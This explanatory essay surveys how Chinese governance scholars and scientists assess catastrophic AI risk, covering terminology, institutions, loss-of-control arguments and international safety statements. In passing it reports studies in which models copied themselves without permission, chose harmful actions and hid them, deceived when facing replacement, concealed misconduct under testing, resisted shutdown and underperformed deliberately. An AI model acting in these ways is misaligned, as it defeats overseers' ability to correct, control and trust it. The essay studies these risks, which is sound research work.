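# How Chinese governance and international-relations scholars assess catastrophic AI risk

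## The scholars, their institutions and the Chinese terms for AI danger

Chinese researchers in public policy, law and international relations disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become. Part of their debate concerns catastrophic risk, the possibility of very large-scale harm such as mass deaths or the failure of critical systems. A narrower part concerns existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its own future. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that AI scientists around the world also disagree about whether powerful systems could threaten humanity and how soon, and that some policy specialists regard the whole subject as a distraction from present harms.

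Chinese academics' views on catastrophic AI risk can affect policy. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach the country's leaders. They add that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so research priorities tend to align with national goals.

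### Four groups of speakers

Foreign reports often attribute a view to "Chinese experts" without giving their occupations. The phrase can cover four groups, which have different expertise and answer to different employers.

Policy scholars study governance, law, public policy or international relations. Xue Lan, who leads the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is probably the best known. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, associate professors of international and public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, are more typical. Policy scholars mostly rely on other people's tests to judge what an AI model can do. When Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua, argues that chatbots lower the barrier to chemical and biological weapons, her evidence is a document by the American company OpenAI on its GPT-4 model and a report by RAND, an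 American research institute.

Many of the Chinese warnings best known abroad come from computer scientists, who build or evaluate AI systems. These scientists include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in an English-language newsletter, covers three more: Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has some commercial reason to stress the dangers.

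Staff at state think tanks do research much like that done at universities, and those who publish on governance under their own names count as policy scholars here. Unsigned institute reports are a different kind of evidence because they are closer to a ministry's working view than to one person's opinion.

The last group consists of analysts at consultancies, investment firms and foreign research institutes who explain China to journalists. They interpret Chinese opinion, sometimes very well, but their comments cannot substitute for it.

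Some people belong to more than one group. Fu Ying was vice minister of foreign affairs before moving to Tsinghua, and Xue has chaired an advisory body of the science ministry. Mixing the groups can still mislead. For example, a set of translations from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, comprises an academic article, a white paper by a ministry's think tank, remarks by a vice minister and the official summary of a cabinet meeting. Arcesati and Creemers (2024) comment on all four together in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, and Rogier Creemers, who teaches Chinese studies at Leiden University, takes them as typical of "state-adjacent experts". Only the article is scholarship. Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism and communication, wrote it with Yao Haolong, then a master's student. A news story that attributed their argument to "Chinese scholars"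 would probably give readers the wrong idea of who made it.

### The main institutions

- Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the academic base of Fu Ying and Xiao Qian, has held talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019.
- The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai works on international rules for AI.
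- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is the state's academy for the social sciences and humanities, with institutes of law and of world politics.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences, its counterpart for the natural sciences, employs Zeng Yi and the group around him, who combine research on brain-inspired AI with work on ethics and governance.
- The China University of Political Science and Law, in Beijing, trains lawyers and officials; Li Qiang, who directs its Military Law Institute, writes on control over AI systems.
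- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a foreign-affairs think tank that researchers abroad generally link to the Ministry of State Security.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is, as Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, put it, a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; it also evaluates AI models.

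A center may publish work by scholars from other institutions. CISS's 2026 essay collection on the misuse of AI opens with a piece by Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, and includes one by Li Qiang.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

"AI risk" can mean misuse, where somebody uses a working system to do harm. Misuse is the subject of the CISS collection by Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security"). Xiao lists cyberattacks, disinformation, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous devices. She considers the weapons danger unlikely, but expects extreme consequences if it happens.

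Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. A car's vision system may misjudge the road even when all its parts work, because its designers did not foresee the conditions.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from an accident, which can be over in a second with the operators still in charge, because the usual remedy of switching the system off or repairing it may not be available.

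Some real cases are hard to classify. Sun Chenghao, a CISS researcher, counts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail as a terrorist use of AI. Chail set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot that encouraged him. He had set up the chatbot himself as a virtual girlfriend, and no terrorist group had built it to recruit him, so a safety engineer could equally call the episode an accident.

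Chinese authors also categorize AI risks differently from one another. Zhang Bo separates *lanyong* (滥用), deliberate abuse, from *wuyong* (误用), literally "mistaken use", which the Logogram essay renders as accidents. He wants legal penalties for the former and careful testing for the latter. Since English translators can use "misuse" for either word, a translated warning about misuse may refer to deliberate abuse or to accidents. The standards committee TC260, in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* of 2024, separated technical flaws from misuse, abuse and malicious use. Xue Lan, in an interview that the newsletter Pekingnology published in English, named malicious use or misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, and called loss of control the most concerning.

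### What the Chinese words cover

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), an everyday word that can also describe a skidding car. Li Qiang, who wrote the entry on it in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing. He proposes that it means either that the system fails to run toward the goals people intended or that people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first condition covers many ordinary malfunctions. His examples also include the "loss of control" of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, where terrorists do the harm and the AI only provides information. *Shikong* can therefore cover all three kinds of danger. Zhang Bo used the idea loosely in 2022, when he remarked that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence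 was still rudimentary. He was referring to the unpredictability of neural networks, not to an AI takeover.

Li also suggests that two tests from international law could apply to AI by analogy. Courts use them to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group. "Overall control" requires that the state organize, coordinate or plan the group's operations, beyond paying and equipping it. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act. An AI agent that completes an assigned job through steps nobody ordered could still be under its owner's overall control, but under the stricter effective control test, most useful agents would already be out of control.

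*Anquan* (安全) is harder to translate, because it means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. When Xiao Qian reports the change in Chinese, she writes the old and new names with the same nine characters, and only the English in brackets distinguishes them. A few lines earlier she translates "AI security" as *anquanhua* (安全化), the term international-relations scholars use for securitization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Her translation therefore implies a criticism of the British move.

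Engineers have noticed the problem too. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), a proposal from Wuhan University, Zhao Xingyu (2026) recommends keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word already used for guards and embassy security, for security. Zhao borrows a test from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety concerns harm the system does to its surroundings and security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system.

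In official use, *anquan* also has a political sense. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, examined national standards for generative AI released in 2025, which list 31 main *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". He therefore warns against assuming that a Chinese commitment to "AI safety" means the same thing as a Western one. His warning is sound for government documents and company pledges, but it applies less to scholars who specify the danger they mean.

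Chinese has several expressions for existential risk but no single fixed one. *Miejue* (灭绝) unambiguously means extinction. *Shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), "survival risk", is softer, since *shengcun* also means subsistence, as in the government's phrase "the right to subsistence". There is also an older vocabulary. Wang Yanyu (2020) writes of the "major risk" of strong AI and of "knowledge that leads to ruin" in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), an article from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science.

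Li quotes, in Chinese and English, a sentence from the 2025 revision of the official framework that shows how much depends on the translator. The drafters undertake to keep the technology *anquan*, reliable and controllable, to guard strictly against *shikong* risks that threaten humanity's *shengcun* and development, and to keep AI always under human control. A cautious translator could turn this into a promise to make AI secure and to prevent unmanaged risks to people's livelihoods. A bolder one could write that AI must be safe because losing control of it threatens human existence. The glossary's English falls in between, with "safe" for *anquan* but "uncontrolled risks" for the *shikong* phrase, which sounds like risks nobody is managing. The closing words about human control favor reading *shikong* as loss of control, but they leave open whether the drafters meant extinction or something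 milder, and the pairing of survival with "development" makes this less clear.

Specialists negotiate over such differences. At their February 2025 meeting in Munich, CISS and Brookings put forward 20 terms for AI risks, and each side then wrote its own definitions of nine of them.

### How Chinese policy writing on AI usually runs

Creemers identifies a common pattern in the CSIS translations, in which the author describes the new technology, weighs its likely benefits against its dangers, and then advises the authorities on how to guide it toward the state's existing goals.

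Huang and Yao's article, which CSIS translated as *A Reshaped World?*, follows this order with a focus on geopolitics. They write that ChatGPT will alter the balance of power between countries and could produce a world of AI haves and have-nots. The dangers they list include manipulation of public opinion, leaks of government data, military uses, easier crime and mass unemployment. They advise China to set up regional organizations for cooperation on large models and to share training data and technology with other countries, as a counterweight to an American-led alliance. CAICT's reports follow the same order but focus more on industry. The preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety governance") begins with the new industrial revolution and a government plan for spreading AI through the economy, then discusses the risks and offers companies a framework for action.

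In a journal article, *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su and Jia (2025) argue against controlling AI the way the world controls nuclear technology. They write that a nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but not where all of it lies, while nobody can say in advance what AI's dangers are or where they will appear. They call this "common ignorance". They also argue that AI depends on open sharing and spreads too widely for one central authority to contain. Nuclear-style secrecy, in their view, would hold back useful applications and widen the gap between countries with AI and those without. They therefore advise governments to design controls that fit the technology.

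This convention limits what a single passage can show about its author's views. A paragraph on the benefits of AI does not make its author an optimist, and an author may include a list of dangers ending with *shikong* for completeness. Authors also write within limits on public speech. How they rank the dangers, and what they ask the state to do about each, are better evidence of what they believe.

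Four positions recur in this literature. Some scholars hold that AI could escape human control and threaten human survival. Others accept that loss of control is possible but put different dangers first, such as misuse, unemployment or falling behind technologically. A third position is that warnings of catastrophe serve American interests, by justifying restrictions on China or by giving American companies authority over the rules. The fourth treats AI catastrophe as a common danger that calls for global public goods, meaning protections that benefit every country and exclude none. These positions are largely compatible, and one scholar may hold several. Xue Lan ranks loss of control as the most concerning risk and also led the drafting of a paper on AI safety as a global public good. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay on the CISS website, Dong Ting (2025) argues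 that countries and companies define AI risk to suit their own interests, and also calls for solid technical research and practical safeguards.

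## The view that AI could escape human control and threaten human survival

Chinese computer scientists were writing about uncontrollable machines well before ChatGPT. In 2015 Huang Tiejun of Peking University described a "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain and keep improving itself. He was hopeful about it, though Logogram also quotes him admitting that people might meet "angels or devils". Six years later Huang and six colleagues wrote *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for security risks of artificial general intelligence") (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most mental tasks about as well as a person. The paper traces AGI's dangers to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that nobody can control.

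Policy scholars who hold this view generally take the technical claims from scientists and concentrate on what governments should do about them.

### Four steps to a permanent loss of control

In this argument, AI begins to improve itself, gains abilities and resources, and pursues goals that people did not choose, and people can no longer correct it. Zeng Yi, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, defends most of this argument. Others have argued for individual steps.

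Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned about self-improving AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that promotes AI safety, he argued that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself. Once it ran its own training, he argued, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for this process, in which each version of a system helps to build a better one, which then does the same job faster.

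In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote a blunter version from computer scientists at Peking University, who wrote that after an "intelligence explosion" the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". "Default" implies that intervention could change the result, which conflicts with "inevitably". The milder reading, that catastrophe follows unless people prepare for it, fits better with what other Chinese scientists have written.

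Huang argued in 2015 that such a system would outstrip people because machines can run without rest, cooperate in any number and use better hardware than brain tissue. A system that could also obtain more computers to run on would be harder to contain. If it copied itself onto them, an operator would have to find every copy to shut it down. In 2025, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory looked for early signs of this by testing whether models would copy themselves without instruction when the load on a system suddenly rose or when the model's own operating resources were cut. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that more than half of the 21 models showed a tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication".

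The claim about an AI system's goals rests on alignment, which means making those goals match what people want. In a January 2026 interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, Zeng called alignment failure and loss of control the most central risks of superintelligence. If a superintelligent system's goals differ even slightly from human values, he argued, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. Suppose a hospital told an AI system to shorten waiting times, and the system began turning away the patients who take longest to treat. A manager at one hospital would notice within days, but a far more capable system running all of a country's hospitals could do great damage before anyone understood the pattern. It might also be skilled enough to persuade its managers that the figures had a harmless explanation.

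Zeng added a second source of bad goals, the internet's vast record of people behaving badly, which he expects a superintelligence to learn from. Fang Binxing, who directs a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University, had pointed to a third source in 2020. Wasil and Durgin quote his warning that AI systems might evolve to the point of defending their "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves.

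Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Deception matters because operators have to notice a fault before they can fix it. The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI collected the quotations to show that China would cooperate.

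Yao had some evidence from a group that included Xu Wei, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute Yao leads. That March, the group had put 12 large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in charge of decisions in simulated wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), across 14,400 runs, many models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous and more prone to deceive, which suggests that better reasoning alone may not solve the problem.

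Zhang Bo of Tsinghua doubts that humans could completely control intelligent machines, even in principle. Logogram quotes his view that machines cannot become intelligent while they "completely obey human 'control'", because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. He does not conclude from this that humanity is doomed, and in 2022 he was more worried about fraud using faked video.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, contains the clearest statement that the loss of control could be permanent, warning of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan were among its co-authors. A co-author may not hold every claim in a paper equally strongly, but Xue later ranked loss of control as the most concerning AI risk, which suggests that he shares this view.

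In *人工智能生存性风险* ("Existential risks of artificial intelligence", 2024), Yao Xu of Fudan University's development institute and Zhang Ao of the university's school of international relations trace most of the present problem to goals that deviate from what people intended. They report that this could end in human extinction, and name changes in warfare and in the climate among the ways AI could cause it. They also write that obstacles remain before today's systems could reach AGI, let alone superintelligence.

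### Zeng Yi, from the Security Council to People's Daily

Zeng gave the best-known Chinese statement of the danger at a UN Security Council meeting on AI on July 18, 2023. The council's official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), lists him as an invited briefer alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. He was therefore speaking as an expert, not for the Chinese government. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke separately. He compared uncontrolled AI to a runaway horse and asked that people always be able to press a stop button.

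*AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), the text of Zeng's briefing published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, gives two separate arguments that AI poses a risk of human extinction. The first is that, in the short term, AI systems can exploit human weaknesses without understanding human life or death, and people have found no way to protect themselves. The second is that, in the long term, people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and Zeng said finding such reasons may take decades. The United Nations' summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence*, omits the long-term argument and gives human weakness as the reason for both the short-term and long-term risks.

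On that argument, a superintelligence could threaten people without hating them, as a builder can pour concrete over an ants' nest without disliking ants. Zeng compared its likely view of people to people's view of ants, and asked why it should treat humans kindly when humans do not treat other forms of life kindly. It is less clear what would count as a "practical reason" to spare people. Zeng told the Council that, according to his group's preliminary research, humans may have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He seems to expect a superintelligence to learn how to treat others from how humans do. It might, but it could also study a kind species and remain indifferent to it.

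In the same briefing, Zeng said that current AI had no real understanding, and he called it misleading for a chatbot to say "I think" when there is no "I" in the model. This is consistent with his short-term argument, because a system can help cause death without understanding it. Zeng does not oppose AI. A month earlier, in *Avoiding catastrophic risks for healthy development of AI* (2023), an article published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, he wrote that the purpose of controlling AI's risks was steady and healthy development.

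Zeng had also told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. He said that large models develop fast enough to turn potential risks into actual ones (*shicun fengxian*, 实存风险) within weeks. The Chinese phrase looks and sounds similar to *shengcun fengxian* (survival risk), so a hasty translator could mistake his remark for a prediction of a threat of extinction within weeks.

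By January 2026 Zeng was citing different evidence. He told People's Daily that, according to research, mainstream language models had resorted to deception when they faced replacement and had hidden misconduct when they detected that they were being tested. He asked what superintelligence might do if present systems already behaved this way. *Superintelligence development* (Zeng, 2026), China Daily's English excerpts from the interview, includes his question about a "super-malevolent" machine but omits both findings and his remark that alignment failure and loss of control are the central risks. He therefore comes across as more speculative in English than in Chinese.

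On a panel that the US senator Bernie Sanders convened in April 2026, Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophic risk, and no practical way to keep it that safe. The standard method of instilling human values in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it toward the ones they prefer. Zeng expects this to fail for a system more intelligent than its raters. He wants superintelligence to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own, rather than only comply with rules as earlier systems did. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he draws on the exemplary person of Confucianism, the pure-souled person of Taoism and the Buddha as examples for superintelligence to follow.

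Zeng fears superintelligence partly because he expects it to have a consciousness of its own, which would make it harder to understand and control. Yet he also treats self-awareness as what would allow it to become moral, and the slides cite research on giving robots a model of their own bodies and a sense of what others are thinking. His solution therefore relies on a property he considers dangerous, and if it failed, it could leave people with a self-aware machine that lacks morality.

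### What policy scholars add

Zheng already made a political argument in his Shanghai talk, warning that rushing AI into use might bring a company or a country a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight and make systems harder to explain. Foreign analysts took notice because he had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, in April. The talk is modest evidence, however, because safety and governance took up only one slide, Concordia AI had found no earlier public comments from him on the subject, and the slide doesn't show what he told the Politburo.

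Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, starts from scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival and asks who would have the authority to act. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, he proposes a "safety valve" that would give the State Council, China's cabinet, the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He wants strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. The power would be in addition to a comprehensive AI law, which China does not have and on which, he acknowledges, its lawyers disagree. The proposal is a small part of a long essay, but it is more specific than anything the scientists offer.

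Zeng also assigns responsibility to states, but the two versions of his interview differ in a politically important way. In the Chinese version, he says that every sovereign state, especially "developed countries" with advanced technology, has a duty to prevent the blind development of superintelligence without rules. China officially calls itself a developing country, so this wording refers mainly to the United States. The English version refers to "countries with advanced AI technologies", which includes China.

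Recent proposals also cover emergency planning. In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report with about 40 contributors for the World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. According to Concordia AI, the report describes shared early-warning systems and international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. China's own preparations are less ambitious. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines for responding to AI incidents, with four levels of severity. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is level two, and large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is level one. The guidelines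 do not mention loss of control, so they give Chinese companies no specific procedure for handling a model that resists being shut down.

The security think tank CICIR has moved toward the loss-of-control view, though its best-known essay on AI does not express it. The head of an office at CICIR's national security research center published the essay in December 2024, and Concordia AI's summary brought it to foreign readers in early 2025. The essay presents AI as the newest and most dynamic area of national security and rejects the idea of developing first and governing later. The dangers it describes include deepfakes, cyberattacks, models that nobody can explain, social disruption and China falling behind other countries. It acknowledges that scientific innovation could set off a catastrophe, and recommends measures against the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear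 weapons. It does not explicitly discuss AI escaping human control, so it does not prove that China's security establishment fears rogue AI.

Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, came closer to this view in an interview in late 2025. She named two global dangers, loss of control over advanced, self-learning AI and strategic misjudgments between great powers that spiral into confrontation. She combined these concerns with sharp criticism of the United States, which she accused of fighting a "tech war" against China.

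Competition between states makes every step of the argument more likely, because a government that fears losing a race has reason to cut testing short. According to Zeng, building the first superintelligence may not require international cooperation, but making sure that it is safe for everyone does. Speaking on the Sanders panel about the institutions that would have to provide this cooperation, Xue Lan said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

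In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan group under the philosopher Yang Qingfeng argues that standard risk management cannot work for superintelligence. Governments using this method identify a hazard, estimate its probability and then choose a response. The group holds that superintelligence would be a new kind of agent rather than a more powerful tool, and that nobody can calculate sensible odds for something that changes the people who deal with it. If the group is right, a government cannot rank loss of control near the bottom of its list of risks merely because it looks unlikely, as a ministry think tank did in 2025.

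Their main example, the death of Jonathan Gavalas, does not support so large a claim. Gavalas, an American, became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and killed himself, and his father has sued Google. The case supports Zeng's short-term worry about AI and human weakness, but it involves no self-improvement, no superintelligence and no system that its owner could not switch off.

### The weakest step

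The most doubtful step in the argument is the one from capable AI to AI with harmful goals of its own. Most of the evidence comes from staged tests. In one of the Shanghai laboratory's two test scenarios, the system was overloaded, and making another copy of itself was a reasonable way to handle the extra work. Doing so without permission is a real fault, but it does not show that the model has a lasting goal of escaping.

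Zeng partly fills the gap with his definition of superintelligence, which he describes as close to a living being with its own consciousness. Readers who doubt that machines can be conscious may dismiss his argument for that reason. But his point that small errors in a goal grow with the system's power applies equally to a machine without consciousness, and his case is stronger when it rests on that point.

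Another objection is that talk of runaway AI draws attention away from the people in charge of it. Cugurullo (2026), a geographer at Trinity College Dublin whose article appeared in Chinese translation in the journal of Jishou University, calls the uncontrollability of AI a myth. He argues that a few powerful actors control AI's creation and spread through undemocratic decisions. Yang's group would answer that it is short-sighted to treat AI as a tool that somebody controls, because people then overlook the dangers that appear only when AI stops behaving like a tool. Cugurullo may well be right about who controls AI today, but a small group of companies can have full control over building a system and still lose control of it later.

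People who hold this view can best answer the objection about staged tests with the research Zeng cites, in which models hid misconduct when they recognized a test. Good test results are then little reassurance. But if bad behavior confirms the danger and good behavior may be concealment, no behavioral test could count against the view. The solution is to examine what happens inside a model instead of relying on its answers. In 2021, Liu and colleagues were already asking for models that people can interpret.

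The evidence has shifted toward this view. The third edition of TC260's safety framework, from September 2026, lists disobedience and deception by models as risks. According to MIRI, it also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, broke out of containment or deliberately underperformed in evaluations. The framework states that AI "has demonstrated a self-accelerating trend" in improving itself, which makes the obstacles that Yao Xu and Zhang Ao saw in 2024 look less solid. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that protection against misuse was improving across frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. These findings don't establish that any model has hostile aims, but they make the worry harder to dismiss as science fiction.

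Finally, Zeng appeals to "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a common phrase in Chinese politics for preparing for the worst case. He argues that waiting to react is too risky when the damage might be permanent, an argument that does not depend on the probability of catastrophe. That is a good reason to prepare, but it is no guide to how much a government should spend or whether its preparations would work. Zhou's safety valve, for example, would have limited reach. The State Council could order a company in Hangzhou to stop training a model, but it could not recall one that people around the world had already downloaded, and it would have no authority over a laboratory in California.

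## What Chinese signatories of international risk statements agreed to

Since 2023, people at Chinese institutions have signed at least ten international texts about AI's most serious dangers, most of them appeals for governments or companies to act together. The requests in these texts differ widely, and most of the Chinese signatories are computer scientists. Campaigners still cite the signatures as evidence of Chinese opinion, as MIRI did when it argued that China would cooperate.

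### The open letters of 2023

The earliest text is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Zeng Yi signed it, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The signatories warned in March 2023 of "profound risks to society and humanity" from AI that rivals human intelligence. They asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market, but said its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

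The *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is a single sentence. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't call for any specific action. The center kept the text short because experts can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

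TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese names among the first 370 or so: Zeng, Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The center's longer list also includes Cai Hengjin, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI. No policy scholar from a mainland university is among the names the center displays. The closest match is Bryan Druzin, who teaches law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan are also absent, although both later signed more specific warnings.

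### The *Science* article and the International Dialogues

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, warned of an irreversible loss of control. Four of its co-authors were at Chinese institutions: the computer scientists Yao and Zhang Yaqin, and the policy scholars Xue and Gao Qiqi, the latter now a professor of international relations and public affairs at Fudan. The article called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called on governments to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable models until adequate protections existed. Xue and Gao therefore endorsed a conditional halt more than a year before the better-known call to prohibit superintelligence.

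Yao and Zhang Yaqin also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signatories of the first four statements.

The participants first met in October 2023 near Oxford. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, an AI safety center at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes their call for global action against "uncontrolled frontier AI development". They wrote that AI could pose an existential risk in the coming decades, and they too asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. All four signatories from Chinese institutions worked in technical fields.

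Xue and Fu Ying joined the signatories at the Beijing meeting in March 2024, which produced the most concrete prohibitions in the series. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed banning the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. It proposed enforcing these limits through domestic regulation and international collaboration. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese model developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also signed.

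In Venice that September, the participants called AI safety a global public good in a statement that appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They asked for international agreements on AI emergencies, safety guarantees from the developers of advanced systems, and more research on how to check whether companies and states keep their promises. The published lists differ on Zhang Yaqin. IDAIS describes him as a participant but leaves him off its Venice list, while *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research organization FAR.AI's website, marks him as a signatory.

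The Shanghai statement of July 2025 makes the strongest claim about existing technology. Its signatories held that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards, and systems that are safe by design.

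Gao signed in Shanghai, as did Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Wei and Hu have closer ties to the state than any professor who signed, but their signatures don't mean the ministry approved the statement.

The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, turned mainly to misuse. Tsinghua University published the statement in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"). The participants expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow. Loss of control appears near the end of the statement, as one of the wider risks ahead.

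The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to make these rules legally binding. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer cannot withdraw them after release. Such delays would directly affect the many Chinese companies that publish open-weight models. The signatories also asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

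The English version of the London statement and its official Chinese translation differ slightly. The English says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese also describes damage as now hard to avoid, where the English has "now likely". These differences are probably mistakes, but they are a reason not to base an account of a signatory's views on one phrase.

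*Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), another university report, identifies Yao and Zhang Yaqin as signatories.

### The calls for red lines and a prohibition

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that no AI system or user may cross, with strong enforcement. The French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, lists dangers including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* quotes the English version, in which the signatories expect that, without action, it will "become increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control".

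Xue, Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Zeng are among the prominent signatories. The campaign's *Individual Signatories* page also lists Liang Zheng, vice dean of Xue's institute at Tsinghua, and several computer scientists. It lists Qi Jiayin of Guangzhou University and Yin Lan of Guizhou Normal University without giving their fields. Four Chinese organizations signed: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Zhipu, under its new name, Z.ai.

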